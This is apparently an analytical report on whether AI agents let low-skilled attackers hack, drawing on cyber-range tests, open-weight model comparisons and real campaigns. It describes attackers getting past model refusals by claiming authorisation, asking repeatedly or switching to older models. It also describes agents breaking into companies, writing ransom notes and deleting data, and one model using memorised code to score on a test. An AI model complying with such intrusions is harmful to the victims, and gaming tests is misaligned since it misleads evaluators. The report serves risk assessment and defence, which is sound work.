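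These are large groups, but people were not randomly assigned to them. Teams that brought a working AI agent had probably prepared more than the average team without one, and casual entrants who tried a single challenge and left would lower the human-only figure. This could also explain some of the narrowing of the gap at the top, because casual entrants don't reach the top 5 percent. Teams with agents did better, but we can't tell from the contest how much of their advantage came from the agents.

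*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one person for almost a year. She was a computer science student and a co-author of the study, with about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems but none in hacking. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent framework, mostly with two Claude models that were already old by 2026. After some practice, she attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the researchers compared her results with those reported by 29 people who had tried the same competition.

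| Challenge | Respondents who solved it | Their average time | Student's time | Their average number of approaches | Student's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours | 4.4 | 19 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 | 5 |
| Nokia (easy) | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour | 2.7 | 5 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours | 2.3 | 20 |
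| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours | 5.0 | 10 |

The novice had never done this before, but she solved four of the five questions, including the hardest, by trying far more approaches than the others and spending less time on each. Failed attempts took little effort with the agent, but it was worse at noticing when a whole line of attack was hopeless. On KDF_Dream, she tried twenty approaches without success, while the one expert who answered the question needed a single attempt.

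Schachner and Wachter say that one student proves very little about novices in general. The comparison group was small, its members reported their times from memory, and most of them already used AI in some way, so it isn't a group without AI. The study is more useful for showing in detail what the agent did for her. Beforehand, she did not know how or where to begin, and she valued the agent most for giving her an overview of the possible approaches and a sensible order to try them in. That fits the onboarding effect in RAND's trial.

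Her experience also mattered on CorpoFeed, officially a beginner's challenge. The framework could not operate a standard debugging tool correctly, so she had to work out by hand a value that the attack needed, which was one reason the challenge took her seven hours. Her background in computer systems let her take over and finish, but a complete beginner with the same framework might well have got no further.

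## How soon do the strongest hacking capabilities become available to anyone?

In RAND's retest, a coding agent solved separate exercises. A cyber range is a harder test in which an attack on a simulated network takes many steps, each building on earlier ones. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attacker starts with a connection to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

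Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also got through "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had got through, in 3 of 10 attempts.

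AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, measures progress by how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For hacking tasks, that length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least roughly every eight months. At that rate, a length of one hour in mid-2025 would have grown to about two and a half hours by April 2026. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a faster doubling, every 5.7 months since 2024.

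Neither trend would have predicted success on a 20-hour attack so soon, but the comparison is rough. The Last Ones consists of 32 much shorter steps, and AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

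AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate networks for office work, administration and research, automated protection on its machines, and no planted route through it. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrator control of the research network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

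On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

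Real networks would be harder in some ways. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders put there. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched it or responded. AISI also had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy, an imaginary company, ran everything on its own premises, which few real companies still do.

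A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Breaking in may be the easier part for a weak attacker, though. In 2024, RAND rated amateurs as more likely to get in than to expand their access afterwards, so the models did the part that amateurs are worse at. AISI did not test whether an amateur could get a model to the same starting point unnoticed.

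Evading detection may remain a weakness for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100 percent in exercises on attacking networks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent in exercises on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network can be hardened without anyone monitoring it.

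Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But in his view, the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Public products and their safeguards

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, so a weak attacker can't simply repeat the result with an ordinary subscription. But the models reach the public quickly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with guardrails that pass risky security questions to a safer model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September and promised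 that ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days.

How much a subscriber can get out of such a model therefore depends on the safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to get around the company's rules on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). They aren't independent, and unlike the developer of a downloaded model, OpenAI can see the earlier attempts. It monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

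Older safeguards did much less. One hacker ran more than 1,000 sessions with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 while breaking into companies, and told the models that his work was authorised. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Uren's explanation is that legitimate security testing and crime look the same unless the user's intent is known. By late 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but for some kinds of request this took forty times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier.

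Developers can address the problem of intent by checking users' identities and giving only approved organisations access to the full hacking abilities, but criminals then have a reason to steal approved accounts. A criminal who takes over an account, or uses one shared by an insider, has the same access as the approved organisation until somebody notices. A developer can hope to spot unusual use among a few hundred approved organisations, but this would be much harder with tens of thousands.

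### How far behind are open-weight models?

Using an open-weight model requires no account. In July 2026, AISI published its first public comparison of such models with closed ones, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which tested single skills such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. AISI had graded the tasks by the experience they usually demand:

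- 18 suited technical people with little background in security.
- 25 suited people with about one to three years in the field.
- 19 suited people with three to ten years.
- 8 suited experts with more than ten years.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

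AISI then gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and stalled there, which put it about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

On the range, however, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier. It got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Evidently, a model that is close to the frontier in single skills can be much further behind in a long attack.

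AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has far fewer ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. The difference matters for forecasting because better software around the model might fix the second problem without new training.

The newest closed models that AISI matched with open ones dated from February, before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It was therefore unknown whether open models would make the same jump. The first evidence came when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average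 and finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

About three months after a model first finished the range, a model whose developer planned to publish its weights did too. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance, so we can infer little about reliability from it. Kimi K3 was clearly behind in developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). On ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The best models reached that outcome in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

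Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit from restrictions on open models, so tests by others are useful. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, which is a reason for caution about such scores. The same memory could help an attacker against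 popular software, but it would help less against a company's private code.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 independently, and Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed GLM-5.3 on a combined index of hacking tests kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Open model | Tester and test | Closed model or level it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
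| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, first completion of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 months |
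| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, attack scenarios | GPT-5.2, the first closed model with similar progress | About 8 months |

The lag is mostly between four and eight months, and it tends to be longer for complete attacks than for single skills. The measurements do not show it shrinking steadily. In AISI's comparison, the only like-for-like one over time, the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but Epoch's later figure for a newer model is at the upper end of AISI's range.

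A short lag can also mean a wide gap in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks 2^(−L/d) times as long as the best model can. Lyptus puts both the doubling time and the lag of open models at 5.7 months, so open models can complete tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks only about a quarter as long. Something like this may have happened in September, when OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra just after GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview on the same benchmark.

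Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's "during 2027". Adding four to eight months to Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to May 2027. This assumes that open developers can keep up with a large jump in capability and will want to publish the result. Z.ai has already held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Somebody who wants to run a model without supervision has to wait for its weights, which can be published some time after the model is released.

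### Prices, hardware and harnesses

A capability that anyone may use can still be too expensive for most people. In AISI's July comparison, an attempt at The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur would pay for 11 attempts with an Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro made the least progress, and on a single network most of its attempts would probably fail at the same point. The saving is clearer on narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models with other hosting companies, so the real costs may differ.

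Strong results are becoming affordable too. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's, and both were within the amateur's budget. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a study from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the browser's code but had not yet reached users. These attacks are not equivalent to the $500,000 Chrome attack in RAND's estimate, because they stop working once people install the update, while a true zero-day may last for months. People who knew the subject also set up the study. Still, a weak attacker could hardly have bought anything similar for $1,000 before.

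Running a model privately costs more upfront than renting one. The hardware for one of the smaller GLM models costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to a personal blog, jyn.dev. That is a rough guess, but it suggests that an amateur would rent instead. Renting is cheaper but leaves records with the hosting company, which removes some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to a criminal. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If that holds for hacking, the hardware cost will delay private use of a given capability by months rather than years.

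Attackers also need a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. AISI's trends report found that in late 2024, the best harnesses from outside developers raised average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 percent over a basic harness. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that a good harness closed most of the gap between open models and Claude Opus in finding software flaws. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that testers should assess the model, harness and tools together, although Booz Allen is a defence contractor and benefits from alarm about such systems.

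A harness is ordinary software, so one skilled person can write it and thousands of unskilled people can use it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that attackers have already used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. The lag is less certain than the table suggests, because an open model can improve after its release if somebody writes a better harness for it. AISI also did not tune its setup to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

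### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Three days after Fable 5's release, for instance, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar order couldn't disable an open model that thousands of people have copied. The developer doesn't know who these people are, and they can run their copies on private machines and pass them on.

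*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reviews the usual protections and finds that most depend on controlling access. These include monitoring and hidden marks in a model's output, which are meant to help investigators trace it. Someone using a downloaded model can switch the marks off.

Training a model to refuse changes some of its weights, the same numbers that make it work. The refusals therefore travel with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them again for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, which weakened its refusals and left it able to do most of its normal work.

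In practice, attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that AISI and CAISI set. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but complied when AISI asked again a few times. A security consultant told Axios in June that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

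### The case for open weights

The same lack of control also benefits honest users. A hospital or a law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. AISI also notes that users can adapt such a model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and rely on it not to change or disappear. By contrast, a business that had built its work around Fable 5 could have lost the model within three days because of the order against it. Researchers also need weights, because some work on how models function and how to make them safe, including some of AISI's own, can't be done through a chat window.

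Open models also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Defenders have to ask about attacks in detail, which safeguards on hacking make difficult. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that criminals can change their methods within a week but a hospital cannot.

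None of these benefits requires a model to be among the best at breaking into networks. A law firm that wants private summaries, for example, doesn't need exploit development. De Gregorio therefore proposes restricting particular dangerous capabilities and leaving the rest of a model open, but admits that this is technically difficult. Programming skill overlaps heavily with skill at finding flaws in programs, and the defenders who gain most from an open model want help finding flaws as much as attackers do.

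### What restricted release can achieve

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive work that grew to about 200 vetted organisations. Before OpenAI released Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level under its own rules. A model reaches that level if it can develop zero-day attacks on many hardened real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both companies now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

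Such restrictions mainly give defenders time. Between the preview of Mythos in April and the release of GLM-5.3 in August, most criminals had nothing equivalent that would work without supervision, and the vetted organisations could search for flaws first. How much those four months helped depends on how many of the flaws the owners of the affected systems then fixed.

Uren argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and he thinks the hacker with 1,000 sessions could now do as well with an open model on his own machine. Safeguards also can't reliably tell criminals from professionals. He therefore thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk, and put their effort into better security.

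Later events have supported much of this. In June, Uren conceded that attackers could not simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign. A month later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated campaign, though only once in ten attempts and against a weak network with no defenders. Uren's advice to improve security is sound whether or not restriction works.

The argument shows that restriction is temporary, but a temporary restriction can still be useful, and how useful depends on the target. A small business with unpatched machines gains little from keeping Astra away from criminals, because older and freely available models are probably enough to break into it. A well-protected company gains more. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every completed one, so an attacker one generation behind would have failed. AI developers are among the companies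 with most reason to be that well protected, and they stand to gain more than most from a delay of four to eight months.

The delay would be less useful if developers of open models released a model of that class without first restricting access to it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models has reportedly covered only certain closed models so far.

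## What have low-skilled attackers done with AI in real cases?

Beginners on the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that AI helped them little. Investigators who recovered attackers' own files, however, have found cases where AI helped a great deal, though not all of those attackers were beginners.

### Lone attackers with coding agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless victims paid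 between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say whether anyone paid.

Anthropic warns in the same report that people with few technical skills can now commit complicated crimes, but this criminal is a doubtful example. They gave the agent a file of preferred methods, with a seven-step checklist for each new network. A beginner would have had to copy such a file from someone or get a model to write it. The agent seems to have helped more by doing the work of colleagues than by supplying knowledge the criminal lacked. DeepMind calls this kind of help throughput uplift.

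The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered a much larger theft because the attacker had left their conversations with Claude publicly accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. The attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that Claude accounted for about 75 percent of the commands run on the victims' machines. One custom tool processed data from more than 300 servers and wrote nearly 2,600 reports on them, the kind of bulk reading that Carlini and colleagues had expected models to take over. The attacker reportedly reached records of more than 195 million identities. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that count presumably includes duplicates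 or people who have died. The Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack when the first reports appeared.

Neither case is strong evidence about beginners. The best evidence on them came in June 2026, in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. It describes the hacker with more than 1,000 sessions, whom GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever refused. He had put his agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner downloaded all his files before cleaning up. The files show that he broke into at least 14 companies.

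The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this", an order to survey a target. Claude looked up the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that he seemed to lack. He was also inexperienced at staying hidden. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location. His agents were copies stolen from other people, so he may have paid little or nothing for the AI.

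He had more trouble making money. Claude ranked the victims by the estimated value of their data in a document called "Goldmine", and OALABS also describes research into selling access and an attempt to steal bitcoin. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything. Most of the few refusals also came at this stage. Hughes and colleagues had identified cashing out as a barrier for criminal businesses, and this beginner apparently still faced it after 14 break-ins.

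Attackers who use AI can have many victims even when AI does little of the work. An operation known as Bissa scanner had made more than 900 successful exploits by April 2026. Its operator used Claude Code to help write and repair the software, but ordinary scanning programs carried out the attacks, as a member of the investigating team explained in iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. The investigators thought the operator was neither unsophisticated nor top-tier.

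A ransomware gang called Aur0ra got a moderate benefit from AI. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Gambit discovered the gang's campaign through a server it had exposed by mistake. The gang used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, in attacks on seven companies. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that AI had made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" (eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*). That is a worthwhile gain for a gang, but much less than enabling a beginner to break into companies.

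### A wider sample

Coding agents keep a record of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected records that hackers had accidentally exposed and published a study of them in August 2026. The records came from people of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos does not say how many people its collection covers, so the study can provide examples of what hackers do with AI but can't show how common they are.

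One man who understood little about programming wanted a tool for knocking websites offline with a flood of traffic. An AI model built a basic version, and he seems to have connected nearly 2,000 hijacked television devices to it. But he could not fix the tool's faults himself, and he met more and more objections from the model as his purpose became obvious, so he had to persuade it again for every repair.

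Other users also got stuck in ways that a success story would leave out:

- A Portuguese-speaking tester, who had to ask how to run the code the model wrote, let it issue more than 500 commands. One job tried around 1.9 million passwords without a single successful login.
- A Chinese speaker's agent took more than 4,200 actions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's cameras, but its attempt to take over the server that held them failed.
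- An experienced bulk emailer with weak programming skills had a model build and run his whole mailing system. The system failed one of the basic authenticity checks for email on every recorded day, and the model spent much of its time repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

At the other extreme, Talos describes a set of agents called Hephaestus that ran attacks from start to finish without supervision and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos concludes that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Beginners got programs that technically worked, but they could not improve or maintain them. Most of the attackers got past the models' safeguards without sophisticated techniques.

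This seems to contradict RAND's retest, in which the agent needed almost nothing from its user, but each of RAND's exercises had a known goal and ended when the agent reached it. The people in Talos's study had to choose their own targets, notice when the model's work was wrong and keep a system running for weeks. Some of them also used older or weaker models. At least for now, an agent that can break into a machine unaided still leaves those jobs to its user.

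### Why careless attackers dominate the record

Most of these detailed accounts exist because the attacker made a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 experts and 100 beginners attack companies with AI, and that 2 of the experts and 20 of the beginners leave their logs where somebody finds them. Researchers who study those logs might conclude that about nine in ten attackers who use AI are beginners, when the true share is half.

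Recovered logs are good evidence that a beginner can break into real companies with an AI agent, because one clear case is enough to show this. But they don't reliably show how many beginners do it, and they probably understate what AI can do for attackers in general, because logs from careful attackers are missing.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because failed attacks are less likely to be reported. Someone who uses an agent and breaks into nothing has no victims to investigate them, and a security company has little reason to publish their logs. Talos did include failures, which makes its study more useful than most. Anthropic can watch attackers without waiting for them to make a mistake, but it sees only its own customers.

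None of these cases has a control group, so none of them measures how much AI helped. OALABS judged from the prompts that the hacker it studied lacked skill, which is probably right, but nobody knows what he would have achieved in the same time with ready-made scripts instead of AI.

### Two campaigns run with Cairn

By the autumn of 2026, attackers had moved from general coding agents to harnesses that run a whole intrusion. One of these is Cairn, an open-source program whose author says it was not meant for hacking. The user gives it a target and a goal. A model then reviews the information gathered so far, picks one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result before the next round. This continues until the model reaches the goal, the model finds nothing more to try, or the user stops it.

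Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed a campaign from its operator's server. The operator wrote in Chinese and wanted money. One harness searched websites for flaws, a second, Cairn, broke in, and a third coordinated the campaign and did much of the work inside victims' systems. Over nine days in August, the first harness did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of real time, running more than three scans at once on average. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree.

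Gambit found stolen details of at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards, all from two companies, and signs of some access to a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major US airline. CNews' *По приказу на китайском ИИ-агенты похитили 600 тыс. банковских карт* (2026) adds that the agents planted card-stealing code on at least 119 websites over the whole campaign. In some break-ins, the agents also destroyed the victim's data while cleaning up, because the operator had given them standing instructions to delete things.

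The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions with the coordinating harness, or about 7.5 per session. Most were short orders, such as "read the vulnerability report and start". But the operator also asked whether planted code would stand out, and told the agent when it had put something in the wrong place. A beginner would not have known to do either. The operator was using the agents to save labour. For the coordinating work, the operator had to use Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models refused.

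The "$25 a company" in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan, not of a break-in. By the operator's own figures, 101 completed scans cost $25.46 on average, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31. Sela estimates that the whole campaign cost between $12,000 and $18,000 in AI use. That is about $440 to $670 per victim if the 27 companies were the only ones, but Gambit believes there were at least tens of others, which would make the average lower. Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, a Bulgarian summary of a Forbes report, gives a total of $8,000. By any of these estimates, one person attacked more than a hundred companies for roughly the $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional for a single operation.

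Gambit's evidence is strong for the stolen cards, which it found on the server, and weaker for some of the other victims. Where it could not check a break-in, it relied on logs of the attack and the agents' own reports. It checked a substantial part of those reports and found that part accurate. According to the Bulgarian summary, some of the companies confirmed an attack, but nobody had established whether the cards were used.

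Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the second campaign by searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn. From early October, he found about two dozen that criminals were using and could watch the agents at work. The busiest operator, who again wrote in Chinese, had started on 25 September. Reuters (via NDTV) reported that instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters sent the agents against more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and that the agents broke into more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours.

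At 23 hours each, a hundred intrusions take 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents completed them in about three weeks, while also making a thousand failed attempts. This comparison overstates the labour saved, because a skilled human would not have needed 23 hours for every site, but it shows why the hours stopped mattering to the operator.

Fagerland estimated that the agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an estimate, not a bill. NorForge's average for a single job, including failures, was about $5 (*ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026)). These numbers can replace the invented ones in the earlier condition for when an attack pays, p × g > c. With c at $5 and p at about one in twelve, an attempt pays on average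 if a break-in is worth more than $60. This calculation leaves out servers, the operator's time and the risk of prison, but almost any company with an online shop is worth at least $60 to a thief who can sell what they find.

It is less clear what the operator gained, because Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents took. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate product support site, and the engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier. The figure of more than 100 breached companies therefore counts breached websites, some of which had little connection to anything valuable. NorForge sells security services and benefits from alarm about attacks, but Reuters examined the activity itself and several victims acknowledged an attack, so the break-ins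 at least seem real.

The two campaigns may have had the same operator. Both used Cairn with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and both targeted online retailers. The timing also fits, since the NorForge campaign began three days after Gambit published its findings on 22 September, and Gambit had already tried to take down its operator's servers by then. But the working methods differed, since Gambit's operator typed prompts throughout. Reuters also mentions that Fagerland watched a different hacker who had stolen a trove of card data, and that person sounds more like Gambit's operator. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* compares the cases without claiming a link.

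Cairn has also been used for suspected espionage. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, including chip suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, suspects Chinese intelligence gathering but thinks one person or a small team ran every operation, often by typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. For at least one target, somebody had already collected useful information. The agents ran on GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek models, and none of them refused. AISI had placed GLM-5.2 and the stronger of the DeepSeek models months behind the frontier, but that gap evidently did not matter much against these targets.

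### ARTEX

ARTEX, another open-source harness, appeared in July 2026 as a tool for people to test their own security. It has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. Like open weights, a harness can't be recalled once it is released. On 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX "enables threat actors with minimal technical expertise to conduct complex, multi-target operations simultaneously" (iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*).

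The FBI also reported that attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. This was the fastest case, not the average, according to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. The same article mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels reachable from the internet in early November. That shows how widely the tool had spread, but some may belong to people testing their own systems.

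Evidence on ARTEX depends less on attackers' mistakes, because much of it comes from victims, police and companies that monitor networks. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate case, an attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents against South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The FBI noted that the banks lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

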